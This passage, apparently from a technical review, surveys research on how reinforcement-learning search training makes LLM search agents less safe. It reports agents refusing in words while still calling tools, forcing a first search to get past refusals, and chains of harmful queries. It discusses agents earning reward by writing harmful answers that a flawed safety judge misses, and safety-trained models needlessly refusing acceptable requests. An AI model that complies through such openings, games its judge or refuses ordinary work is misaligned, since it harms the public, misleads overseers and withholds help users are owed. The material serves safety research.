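| Qwen 7B, trained, free to refuse | 92.5 | 89.5 | 72.3 |
| Qwen 7B, starting model, search first | 75.3 | 74.8 | 37.0 |
| Qwen 7B, trained, search first | 71.8–76.7 | 65.4–73.1 | 22.7–29.4 |
| Llama 3B, trained, free to refuse | 97.1 | 96.2 | 41.3 |
| Llama 3B, starting model, search first | 79.2 | 78.1 | 22.5 |
| Llama 3B, trained, search first | 74.0–79.3 | 70.9–73.2 | 12.6–13.5 |

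The trained agents did about as badly on refusal as their starting models, or slightly worse. Search training had a clearer effect on the safety of their queries, which fell by a further 8 to 14 points for Qwen and 9 to 10 for Llama. The comparison is approximate because the two sets of scores may come from different instructions and versions of the test. It suggests that the starting models' refusals were already fragile, and that search training mainly made the queries less safe once the agent had failed to refuse.

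The order matters because a language model chooses each word based on the preceding text. An agent that has just refused is likely to write a harmless query, while one that has already written a harmful query and received results is likely to use them, as it did throughout training. Yang and colleagues measured how closely the first query resembled the request, on a scale where 1 means nearly identical in meaning. For Qwen, the similarity rose from 0.62 when the agent was free to refuse to 0.86 when it had to search first. For Llama, it rose from 0.79 to 0.91. Both conditions used trained agents, so the comparison shows the effect of the order but not of the training.

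The team also had the agents begin with agreeable words instead of a search, to check whether any interruption of the refusal would do the same damage. Qwen's query safety fell only to 60.0, versus 22.7 in the worst search-first case. Llama's fell to 25.2, about twice its search-first score. The harmful queries therefore depend heavily on starting with a search, but the harmful answers depend on it less, at least for Llama, whose answer safety fell to 73.1 after the agreeable opening and to between 70.9 and 73.2 after a search.

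A brief refusal did not protect the agents either. When the researchers supplied a one-sentence refusal and then had the agent search, Qwen's answer safety fell from 89.5 to 70.9 and Llama's from 96.2 to 81.5. The refusal scores stayed above 90, but they included the supplied sentence. Yang and colleagues suggest that a refusal leads to safer searches only when the model then reasons about a harmless alternative.

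### One harmful query after another

When the first results didn't contain the requested information, the trained Qwen agent often noted that they lacked detail and ran a more specific search. The reward for correct answers reinforces this persistence, which is useful on a trivia question because a second or third search may supply the missing fact. The trained agent's queries were less safe than the unforced agent's at each of the first five positions.

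In a harsher test, which the team treats as an upper bound, the agents had to search ten times before writing anything else. Qwen's answer safety fell to 50.9 and Llama's to 59.0. Llama's queries became safer after the first three to five, shifting from methods of attack to ways of preventing attacks, which raised its average query safety from 12.6 to 34.8. Its answers were still less safe than with one forced search. A few harmful searches at the start may be enough to make the answer less safe, even when later searches improve the average.

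Larger models had the same weakness. With GRPO and web search, a single forced search lowered the 14-billion-parameter Qwen agent's refusal score from 94.5 to 77.0 and its answer safety from 92.5 to 74.3. For the 32-billion-parameter agent, refusal fell from 96.0 to 80.8 and answer safety from 97.8 to 85.5. The 14-billion-parameter agent's query safety was only 22.8 even when it was free to refuse, so an agent can have a high refusal score and still write very unsafe queries.

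Yang and colleagues tested copies of the models saved during 200 steps of GRPO and found that queries became less safe as accuracy on ordinary questions rose. The decline in safety was visible after as few as 50 steps. Zhan and colleagues trained their agents for 300 steps, so stopping slightly earlier is unlikely to avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues also found that the models' internal states moved steadily in a direction associated with harmful searches.

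The Oxford study used only one training seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training, for each configuration. The decline recurred in several models, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. Chance could more easily explain smaller differences, such as those between algorithms.

### Refusing in words while using the tool

Yang and colleagues attribute harmful searches to reinforcement learning and refusals to instruction tuning. But models can refuse a request in writing and still act on it even without search training. Nawal and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models that had not gone through search training for the experiment, giving them the address of a relevant page with each harmful request. In 33.6% of the calls to open the page, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn, after making the call. For Qwen2.5-7B the share was 43.2%. Once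 the models had opened the page, they answered harmfully 74.5% of the time on average.

The models do take some account of harm when deciding whether to open a page. When the researchers kept the same address but asked only for a summary, the models opened it at least 95% of the time, compared with 8% to 90% for the harmful requests. The action requested mattered more than the topic. Replacing the action, such as explaining how to produce a drug, with a neutral phrase changed the rate by 19 percentage points, while replacing the topic changed it by 8.

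Nawal and colleagues also trained each model on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which included tool calls. In three models, this cut harmful calls by 20 to 62 points and left nearly all harmless calls intact. The other four lost some or all of their ordinary tool use, or malfunctioned. Training on written refusals therefore affects tool use, but the effect varies too much between models for a developer to rely on it.

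Fetching a page to fulfil a harmful request may itself make the model more compliant. In an earlier experiment with eight models, Nawal and colleagues compared this with fetching the same page for a harmless reason before the harmful request was made. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 2.66 when the model fetched the page for the harmful request and 2.44 when the request came afterwards. The difference was small, but it was statistically significant in seven of the models. The page's content can't explain it, because the page was identical in both cases.

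Newer and larger models have a similar problem with tools in general. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, with and without tools. Every model had a higher rate of failing to refuse with tools on all three test sets, and the average rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them. A model that refuses reliably without tools may therefore refuse less reliably with them, though the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search training.

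### From unsafe queries to harmful answers

An unsafe query matters mainly if it leads to a harmful answer. Zhan and colleagues grouped their agents' responses into those with no search, only safe searches, or at least one unsafe search. On RRB and StrongREJECT, responses were harmful least often without a search and most often with an unsafe one. The correlation across agents was 0.75. On WildTeaming, where harmful rates were high even without a search, the pattern weakened or partly reversed.

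Unsafe queries and harmful answers would be correlated even if the queries did no damage, because an agent inclined to comply with a request is more likely to produce both. Blocking unsafe searches is a better test of whether the queries do damage, since it removes the results but leaves the agent's tendency to comply unchanged. When Zhan and colleagues did this with their answer-only 7-billion-parameter agent, the harmful rate fell by only 1.9 points on RRB, 5.2 on StrongREJECT and 2.6 on WildTeaming. Removing unsafe documents from the results helped even less.

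Blocking unsafe queries reduced harmful answers more in Shen and colleagues' study, which used a larger model as the filter and untrained agents. The average harmful rate fell from 52.1% to 43.5% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 20.5% for Llama, with most of the drop coming from WildTeaming. In both studies most of the harmful answers remained, so unsafe queries are more useful as a warning sign of harmful answers than as an explanation for them.

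Safe-looking queries can also precede harmful answers, as Shen and colleagues observed in all the agents they compared. They describe two ways this happens. An agent can divide a harmful task into questions that each look innocent, then combine the answers. It can also start with a legitimate search and misuse the results. Zhan and colleagues give the example of an agent that looks up real kidnapping cases to explain the legal consequences, then repeats operational details from them. The harmful content doesn't have to come from the retrieved text. In Nawal and colleagues' page-fetching experiments, it came from the model's own knowledge, which helps explain why pages that warned against an activity still made compliance more likely.

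Whether training makes agents search more often on harmful requests is less certain. Zhan and colleagues found that it did, and that a larger share of responses included unsafe searches. Their answer-only agent searched on 72.8% of RRB requests, 68.6% of StrongREJECT requests and 62.5% of WildTeaming requests. Shen and colleagues instead measured the average number of steps per request. Across the same three test sets, it was 4.98 for both the untrained Qwen agent and the answer-only agent. The answer-only agent was still more harmful, so harmful output can rise without an increase in the average number of steps. Both findings could hold if training made more responses include a search but shortened the longest ones.

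### Conflicting results for PPO and GRPO

In the Oxford study, GRPO reduced query safety more than PPO did. In Zhan and colleagues' study, however, the GRPO agent gave safer final answers than both the PPO agent and the untrained one. Both results could be right, because the two teams measured different behaviour. An agent may refuse more often when it has the choice and still write less safe queries when it has to search. Zhan and colleagues found that the GRPO agent's safe responses were less helpful, which would fit that explanation, but they did not report the safety of its queries separately.

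The training set-ups also differed in ways that could affect the ranking:

| Setting | Yang and colleagues | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient, PPO | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| KL coefficient, GRPO | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Search limit in training, PPO | 2 | 3 |
| Search limit in training, GRPO | 4 | 3 |
| Extra reward for searching | Yes, through the format | No |
| Extra stabilising term for GRPO | None reported | Penalty on falling likelihoods |

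Yang and colleagues allowed the GRPO agents twice as many searches as the PPO agents, which gave them more practice at following one query with another. Their reward for searching may also have affected GRPO more. As the hard-question example shows, GRPO enlarges a reward difference of 0.1 when no rollout in the group is correct, and PPO has no equivalent rescaling within a question. Zhan and colleagues' reward gave no credit for searching itself. Neither team tested this explanation.

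The stronger KL penalty in Zhan and colleagues' GRPO training could have limited a loss of safety, but it does not explain why the agent became safer than the model it started from. Some other part of the training must have made the agent more cautious or its answers less detailed, and the published results do not show which part.

GRPO's instability adds to the uncertainty. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* attributes GRPO's collapses to a gradual fall or stagnation in the probability that the model assigns to its own responses, both correct and incorrect. The decline starts early and reinforces itself, and Zhan and colleagues added their stabilising term to counter it. Yang and colleagues had only one run per configuration, and a second run of such a sensitive algorithm could give a noticeably different result. A fair comparison would need equal KL strength,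 the same reward and search limit, several runs per algorithm, and scores for both queries and answers.

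## Mixing harmful requests into the training questions

An agent trained only on trivia questions gets no reward for handling a harmful request well, so most reward-based remedies start by adding harmful requests to the training questions. Because these requests have no reference answer, exact match can't score them, and they need a separate reward.

### One reward for each source

Zhan and colleagues shuffle trivia questions and harmful requests into a single training set. The source of each prompt $x$ determines which reward applies to the rollout $y$:

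$$r(x,y)=\mathbf{1}\{x\in D_{\text{utility}}\}\,r_{\text{utility}}(x,y)+\mathbf{1}\{x\in D_{\text{safety}}\}\,r_{\text{safety}}(x,y).$$

Here $D_{\text{utility}}$ is the set of trivia questions and $D_{\text{safety}}$ is the set of harmful requests. The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces is true and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is always zero. The agent earns the usual exact-match reward on trivia questions, and on harmful requests it earns a reward for safe, useful answers and safe queries.

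The program that computes the reward has access to each prompt's source, but the model receives only the prompt. The model would earn nothing on the trivia questions if it refused everything, and it would lose reward on the harmful requests if it answered everything. To do well on both, it has to use their wording to distinguish them.

Mixing also extends the usual KL penalty to harmful requests, which helps to preserve existing refusals but equally slows any improvement on them.

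The balance between accuracy and safety depends on the share of harmful prompts and, in PPO, on the relative size of the two rewards. Zhan and colleagues multiply the safety reward by 0.5 when they train with PPO. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels such a factor, so the share of harmful prompts matters more.

### Training for accuracy first and safety afterwards

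A developer could instead train the agent on harmful requests after finishing the accuracy training. Zhan and colleagues decided against this because of a result in *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). That study used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to reason at length. Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned it to imitate safe responses to 1,000 harmful questions, making five passes over the data.

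The study compared two sets of responses. DirectRefusal pairs each question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain includes long reasoning before each answer. The table shows each model's average accuracy on two mathematics tests and one science test, and the share of 1,000 harmful prompts it answered harmfully.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
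|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model less accurate than before it learned to reason. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7.1 points and removed about half of the harmful answers. Almost half of that drop in accuracy comes from AIME24, a competition with only 30 problems, where the model solved three fewer.

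Huang and colleagues call this loss the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and $\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)$ its performance afterwards, the tax is

$$\max\big(0,\ \mathcal{J}_r(\theta_0)-\mathcal{J}_r(\theta)\big).$$

The tax varied between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model of the same size lost only 1.0 point on the science test, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a larger DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain responses, so they resembled the text this model already produced. A third model, LIMO-32B, lost 8.1 points and became no safer, with its share of harmful answers going from 29.5% to 30.5%.

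These results are weaker evidence for mixing than they appear. Huang and colleagues used reasoning models without search, trained them by imitation and did not test mixing. DirectRefusal also teaches the model to cut its reasoning short, which could explain much of the damage on problems that need long reasoning. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own rollouts, so if familiar text does reduce the tax, a second stage of reinforcement learning might do less damage than these figures suggest.

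Other researchers keep the two stages and try to make the second less damaging. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that filter safety examples written by an existing reasoning model, or that freeze the weights most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning on prompts of moderate difficulty, which suits GRPO because a prompt provides no training signal when every rollout gets the same score.

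In at least one comparison, the mixed recipe did not visibly lower a search agent's accuracy. Zhan and colleagues' mixed 7-billion-parameter agent scored 54.9% on TriviaQA, the same as their answer-only agent. They did not train a two-stage agent on the same data, and one might have done just as well.

### How many harmful requests

Zhan and colleagues combine 79,168 trivia questions with 12,204 requests from the WildTeaming training set, so about 13% of their prompts are harmful. Shen and colleagues use 8,000 questions and 2,000 WildTeaming requests, so 20% of theirs are harmful. Their method, COMPASS, corrects individual steps of a rollout instead of rewarding whole rollouts. It has two training stages, both with four ordinary examples for every safety example, so it avoids a final stage made up only of harmful requests.

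The difference in the amount of training data is smaller than the prompt counts suggest, because COMPASS explores many possible search paths for a harmful request and can turn one request into several training examples. COMPASS still took only 22 GPU hours, including data preparation, compared with 175 for Shen and colleagues' own run of Zhan and colleagues' method.

Shen and colleagues also trained COMPASS on smaller training sets with the same ratio of ordinary to harmful prompts. The first row shows the untrained Qwen agent.

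| Harmful prompts | All prompts | RRB harmful rate (%) | StrongREJECT harmful rate (%) | TriviaQA exact match (%) | TriviaQA F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 37.3 | 32.3 | 38.2 | 51.2 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 18.1 | 19.8 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 16.2 | 17.3 | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | 14.1 | 16.6 | 45.4 | 53.6 |

The first 500 harmful prompts brought most of the benefit, cutting the RRB harmful rate by about half. Each doubling after that lowered the rate by roughly two more percentage points. With 919 requests in RRB, each rate has a standard error of a little over one percentage point. The drop from a single doubling could therefore be noise, but the full drop from 18.1% to 14.1% probably isn't.

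The number of ordinary questions grew along with the number of harmful requests, so this experiment can't separate their effects. The extra ordinary questions probably explain the rise in TriviaQA accuracy. Exact match rose by 4.4 points across the three sizes, although Shen and colleagues describe accuracy as highly stable, and the agent trained on the smallest set had an F1 score two points below the untrained agent's. A team with little data may therefore run short of ordinary questions before harmful requests.

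The experiment also doesn't show what share of harmful prompts works best. Testing this would require varying that share while keeping the total number of prompts fixed, which neither search team reports doing.

Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, ran that kind of test outside search. They added a training stage between Qwen3-4B's pretraining and its instruction tuning, in which the model learned to predict worked reasoning for both harmful and ordinary prompts. Attacks on the finished model succeeded 47% of the time when the mix contained no harmful prompts. When it contained only harmful prompts, attacks never succeeded, but the model refused 88% of the harmless requests in XSTest and its average score on ordinary tasks fell to 45%. Of the five proportions of harmful prompts tested, only 25% kept attack success below 9%, needless refusals below 10% and the average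 score on ordinary tasks above 81%.

The best share of harmful requests may be different for reinforcement learning with a search tool, which uses a different kind of data and training signal. Still, the failures at both low and high shares are a reason to tune the ratio rather than add as many harmful requests as possible.

### Leaving out one of the two sources

Yang and colleagues developed a penalty on internal signs of a harmful search and tested it in search training with and without harmful requests. Their standard version applied the penalty during GRPO training on ordinary questions alone. A second version added 8,000 harmful examples, which received the penalty but no reward for an answer. The two versions restored safety about equally well.

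A third version used 32,000 harmful examples alone. The model either stopped searching or wrote the placeholder word "query" instead of a real query. Both responses make sense because the model was penalized for harmful queries and had no trivia questions on which to earn a reward for useful ones. Such an agent might look safe on a test of harmful requests, but it would be useless for search.

The second version doesn't show that harmful requests are unnecessary in general. The penalty already gave the model a safety signal on ordinary questions, which exact match doesn't. Yang and colleagues had also used 600 harmful instructions before training to find the internal pattern that they penalised, so their method still depended on harmful requests. The comparison is also imperfect because the version with mixed data added a bonus for queries that leaned towards harmless, while the standard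 version only applied the penalty.

Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence that harmful prompts matter when the reward depends only on the final response. They used GRPO to train models on 5,000 prompts, either a balanced mix of safety and general prompts or general prompts alone. As in Zhan and colleagues' objective, the reward depended on the type of prompt. A judge model scored responses to safety prompts for safety and helpfulness, and responses to general prompts only for how well they did the task.

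Qwen3-4B trained without the safety prompts finished 13.2 points lower on safety, measured as the percentage of attacks that fail, than the balanced model, which trained on both safety and general prompts. The two models scored about the same on ordinary tasks, even though the balanced model trained on fewer general prompts to keep the total number of prompts equal. The 13.2-point gap is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that training on general prompts made the model less safe than it was at the start.

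The effect of including harmful prompts depends heavily on the model's earlier training. The first version of Qwen3-4B had received no instruction tuning. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version that had gone through their extra training stage, leaving out the safety prompts lowered the score by only 1.4 points. Search agents usually start from instruction-tuned models, which have some safety training but not this kind, so the benefit for them could fall between the two figures or outside them. None of the models tested used a search tool. Search agents also write queries, which a reward on the final response can't check directly.

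### Tests that resemble the training data

Zhan and colleagues draw their 12,204 training requests and 500 WildTeaming test requests from the same collection. The test requests come from a separate split but use the same kinds of disguise, so the WildTeaming result measures how well the agent handles new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on. RRB and StrongREJECT are better tests of whether the safety training generalises, although their requests are mostly plainer and so may be easier to recognise as harmful.

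The table compares harmful rates for agents with no search training, with answer-only training and with Zhan and colleagues' mixed training. The second and third groups come from Shen and colleagues, who repeated the method with the same numbers of questions and harmful requests.

| Team, model and training | RRB | StrongREJECT | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues, Qwen 7B, untrained | 29.1 | 27.3 | 83.9 |
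| Answer-only | 32.4 | 36.3 | 87.3 |
| Mixed | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen 7B, untrained | 37.3 | 32.3 | 86.8 |
| Answer-only | 44.4 | 41.9 | 87.0 |
| Mixed | 18.7 | 17.9 | 23.4 |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 8B, untrained | 16.4 | 10.2 | 55.2 |
| Answer-only | 49.1 | 22.5 | 60.2 |
| Mixed | 18.6 | 19.8 | 35.9 |

With Qwen, the benefit clearly extended beyond WildTeaming in both studies, though it was much smaller in the repeat study, which also used a different judge. With Llama, mixed training made the agent safer than answer-only training did on all three tests. But compared with the untrained agent, the mixed-trained agent was safer only on WildTeaming. Its harmful rate was 2.2 points higher on RRB and nearly twice as high on StrongREJECT. Learning to resist disguised requests did not fully protect Llama's existing refusals of plain ones. Adding plain harmful requests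 to the training set might help, but Shen and colleagues did not test this.

Neither recipe describes a third set of prompts containing acceptable questions on sensitive subjects. A toxicologist may need to know which drug combinations are fatal, and a bank employee may need to know how criminals hide the source of their money. Trivia questions seldom resemble these, and WildTeaming requests cover similar subjects but call for a different response. An agent could therefore earn a high reward in training by holding back on every sensitive subject. It could also learn to distrust users who explain their profession, since WildTeaming disguises some requests as role-play.

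The safety reward can encourage the agent to do more than refuse, but the best response to a harmful request still withholds the operational detail. The agent never practises fully answering a question that only sounds dangerous. Zhan and colleagues tested their agents on 300 prompts from OR-Bench, which tests for needless refusals. The answer-only agent refused 1.0% of them, and the mixed agent refused 12.1%. To directly teach the agent to tell harmful requests from those that only sound harmful, a developer could add acceptable requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones and reward complete answers to them.

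## Rewarding safe and useful final answers

For harmful requests, Zhan and colleagues base the reward on the safety label and helpfulness score that GPT-OSS-20B gives the final response. A small extra term depends on the safety of the search queries.

### From verdict to reward

For a harmful request $x$ and a rollout $y$, the score of the final answer is

$$s_{\text{final}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}-1.5 & \text{if the answer is unsafe,}\\ H(x,y) & \text{if the answer is safe,}\end{cases}$$

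where $H$ is the helpfulness score. A well-formatted response earns this score. A badly formatted one loses 0.1 and gets no positive credit, so even a safe and helpful response ends up at −0.1. In PPO training, Zhan and colleagues multiply the result by 0.5.

The table applies the formula to possible responses to a request for a way to launder money. The last column shows a variant in which every safe answer scores 4.

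| Final response | Verdict | Reward | Reward in the variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | Safe, 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Refusal with an account of the legal consequences | Safe, 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Partial answer, or useful lawful alternatives | Safe, 3 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Full answer that breaks no rule | Safe, 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Workable method | Unsafe | −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Any safe response in the wrong format | Safe | −0.05 | −0.05 |

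A correct answer to a trivia question earns 1, compared with 0.5 for a bare refusal and 2 for a fully helpful safe answer. A score of 4 requires answering the whole question in detail, which can rarely be done safely when the request is truly harmful, so the realistic maximum for such requests is probably 1.5.

Under this reward, an agent can score higher on average by attempting a response than by refusing, even when the risk of an unsafe result is fairly high. Suppose refusing earns 0.5, while attempting a response earns 1.5 if it is safe and −0.75 if it is unsafe. Attempting earns more on average as long as the chance of an unsafe result is below 44%. Doubling the penalty for unsafe answers would lower that limit only to 33%. Zhan and colleagues did not test other penalties.

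### Paying every safe answer the same

The variant in the last column is an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect. With a flat reward, a bare refusal earns the maximum with almost no risk. A more useful answer can't earn more, and it could be unsafe and earn −0.75. The flat reward therefore encourages the agent to refuse and stop.

The results for the 7-billion-parameter agent match this reasoning:

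| Test set | Helpfulness given safety, full reward | Helpfulness given safety, flat reward | Harmful rate, full reward (%) | Harmful rate, flat reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRB | 2.69 | 1.81 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 2.65 | 1.70 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WildTeaming | 2.16 | 1.45 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Both agents respond safely to more than 97% of the requests in each set, so the two helpfulness averages cover almost the same requests. Rewarding helpfulness made the safe answers more useful without raising the harmful rate.

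The size of the improvement is less certain. The flat reward removes the incentive to be useful, but it also raises the reward for a bare refusal from 0.5 to 2.0, which more than doubles the gap between refusing and answering unsafely. A flat score of 1 would have isolated the effect of removing the incentive. GPT-OSS-20B also supplied both the training reward and these scores, so the full-reward agent may partly have learned to write responses that this judge scores highly. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the full-reward agent's RRB responses an average helpfulness score of only 2.27, and Zhan and colleagues did not have Claude score the flat-reward agent's helpfulness. They did use Claude to count refusals of acceptable requests, which were more than twice as common with the flat reward, so the direction of the effect is probably real.

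When Zhan and colleagues removed the reward for safe queries, adding the helpfulness score did reduce safety. It raised helpfulness on RRB from 1.84 to 2.42, but it also raised the harmful rate from 3.0% to 8.9%.

### Safe completions at OpenAI

Zhan and colleagues took their goal and their four-point scale from OpenAI's work on GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to give safe completions, which help as far as policy allows but leave out operational detail.

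OpenAI's earlier models had learned to decide whether to comply or refuse based on the request, which made them sensitive to its wording. Yuan and colleagues give the example of two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The o3 model answered the neutrally worded request in full and flatly refused the more pointed one. Such requests are dual-use, meaning the information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

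The new training has two stages. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r=h\cdot s,$$

where $s$ measures compliance with the content policy from 0 to 1 and $h$ measures helpfulness from 0 to 1. A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns nothing, however helpful it is. If a very helpful answer ($h=0.9$) commits a minor violation ($s=0.5$), it earns 0.45. A fully compliant answer that offers good alternatives ($h=0.6$) earns 0.6. The helpfulness score counts both direct help and indirect help, such as a clear explanation for declining.

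Zhan and colleagues replace the graded safety score with a yes-or-no label and a fixed penalty. This simplifies the judge's task but discards information that could help training. If every attempt at a request is unsafe, they all score −1.5, and the final answers give GRPO no training signal. With a graded score, the least harmful attempt could still receive a higher reward than the others.

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The controlled pair had a set-up like that of OpenAI's o4-mini, and its two models were meant to differ only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differ in many other ways too. The researchers drew about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT use, generated four responses to each, and had a reasoning model grade them.

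In the controlled pair of models, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. The helpfulness of safe responses rose by more than a point on malicious prompts, which the other model tended to refuse outright, and slightly on the rest. The only loss of safety was a small one on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing, and Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra failures were minor.

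Their measurements of severity support this. Across the prompts, the safe-completion models' unsafe responses tended to be less harmful than the refusal-trained models'. On 620 biological-risk prompts, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also compared the models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the controlled safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. This is stronger evidence than the automated scores because the reviewers had no part in the training reward.

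OpenAI changed its policy as well as its reward. The earlier policy required the model to refuse requests for instructions for wrongdoing, while the new one allows broad overviews that don't meaningfully help someone do harm. Rewarding helpfulness has little effect if the policy leaves the model nothing useful to say. The reward and the tests covered only final responses, so they provide no direct evidence about how such a model would search.

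### Different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts

OpenAI's formula covers all safety-related prompts, including acceptable ones, while Zhan and colleagues' covers only harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 add harmless prompts and give them their own reward: *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues), *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues), and *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues). All three trained their models without a search tool.

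| Study | Reward on harmful prompts | Reward on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Safety score | The safety score, or the average of safety, utility and honesty if that is lower |
| Zhou and colleagues | Half for safe reasoning that recognises the harm early, half for a safe answer | 1 minus a refusal score |
| Lee and colleagues | 1 minus the probability that the response is harmful | Helpfulness minus the probability that the response is a refusal |

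Taking the lower of two scores prevents a response to a harmless prompt from earning a high reward for caution alone. A needless refusal that scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.5 for honesty earns only the average, 0.5. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues removed these category-specific rewards from their method, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 7.8% of XSTest's safe prompts instead of 1.2%. A KL penalty applied only to harmless prompts also helped. Without either measure, the model refused 14.4%.

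Zhou and colleagues also reward the reasoning because a model can reason its way towards helping with a crime and still end with a safe answer. Their reward is a timing factor multiplied by a score for the safety of the whole reasoning text. The timing factor depends on how early in its reasoning the model first recognises the harm and turns away from it. If this happens in the third of ten sentences, the factor is 0.8. A model that gives a safe answer without recognising the harm gets at most half the full reward.

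The training set contained 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 acceptable ones chosen because they tend to trigger refusals. One 8-billion-parameter model's helpfulness score on difficult acceptable prompts rose from 67.6 to 91.2 out of 100, while a 14-billion-parameter model that already scored 97.8 fell to 96.8. In tests where an attacker supplied the opening words of the reasoning, 97.4% of final answers were safe when training rewarded the reasoning, compared with 99.4% when it rewarded only the safety of the final answer.

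*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training a model to explore risky interpretations in its reasoning, then recover and give a safe answer. This reduces needless refusals. Exploring risky interpretations is probably more dangerous in a search agent, because its reasoning leads directly to queries.

Lee and colleagues found that rewarding helpfulness on harmless prompts can help keep a safety-trained model useful. When they rewarded a Llama model only for avoiding harm and needless refusals, it won just 23% and 34% of comparisons with the original model on ordinary instructions in two runs. Adding a reward for helpfulness on harmless prompts raised these figures to 59% and 53%. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 28.7% to 1.7% and 3.3%. The effect on needless refusals was mixed. On a hard set of acceptable prompts, the original model refused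 28.7%, while the two trained versions refused 42.8% and 22.9%.

Larger developers have also had trouble training models to refuse harmful requests while still helping with harmless ones. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a judge that scores responses to both kinds of request and considers earlier turns of the conversation. Reinforcement learning still tended to improve refusal of harmful requests but reduce compliance with harmless ones, and a later training stage tended to have the opposite effects.

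In all three designs in the table, a bare refusal of a harmful prompt can earn close to the maximum reward. These designs protect helpfulness on acceptable requests but do not require useful alternatives on harmful ones. Zhan and colleagues do the opposite. A search agent could use both kinds of reward, but none of these studies tested that combination with a search tool.

### When the judge is wrong

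The reward is reliable only if the judge labels responses accurately. Llama Guard 4, a model built specifically to detect unsafe text, matched only 78.1% of the safety labels that Zhan and colleagues assigned by hand, compared with 89.1% for GPT-OSS-20B and 94.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Zhan and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-20B for its balance of reliability and efficiency.

Its helpfulness scores are less reliable. Their rank correlation with the human scores (Kendall's tau) is 0.50, which means that, ignoring ties, they put about three in four pairs of responses in the same order as the human scores do. Claude did only slightly better, at 0.55. Each step on the helpfulness scale changes the PPO reward by 0.5, so the agent gets a noisy signal about which safe answer is best.

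The judge's instructions also introduce a bias. The judge has to label a response unsafe if in doubt, and the unsafe categories include specialised legal advice. Zhan and colleagues want the agent to offer high-level legal context, so a detailed legal explanation could be penalised.

For safety, the judge's overall error rate matters less than which answers it gets wrong. Suppose the judge mistakes a detailed harmful answer for a safe one and scores it 4, giving a reward of 2.0. On average, such answers will earn more than a bare refusal only if the judge makes this mistake more than 45% of the time. An overall error rate of 11% is far below that, but the rate could be much higher for one topic or style of writing. If it exceeds 45% there, reinforcement learning can push the agent towards those harmful answers.

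Zhan and colleagues use GPT-OSS-20B as the judge both in training and in measuring the agent's harmful rate. If training teaches the agent to write harmful answers that the judge misses, those answers won't be counted in the test either, and the results will show an improvement. Rescoring with Claude is a useful check. It identified more harmful responses from the trained agent than GPT-OSS-20B did, though still far fewer than from the answer-only agent.

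A judge that is accurate on one sample may also become less accurate as training changes the model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human-verified labels, covering several models and attack methods. Accuracy often fell close to chance when the model, attack or topic changed. The study labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so it provides more evidence about false alarms than about missed harm. Both errors matter in training, because false alarms would push an agent towards refusing and missed harm would let it earn reward for unsafe answers.

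### Testing a judge before and during training

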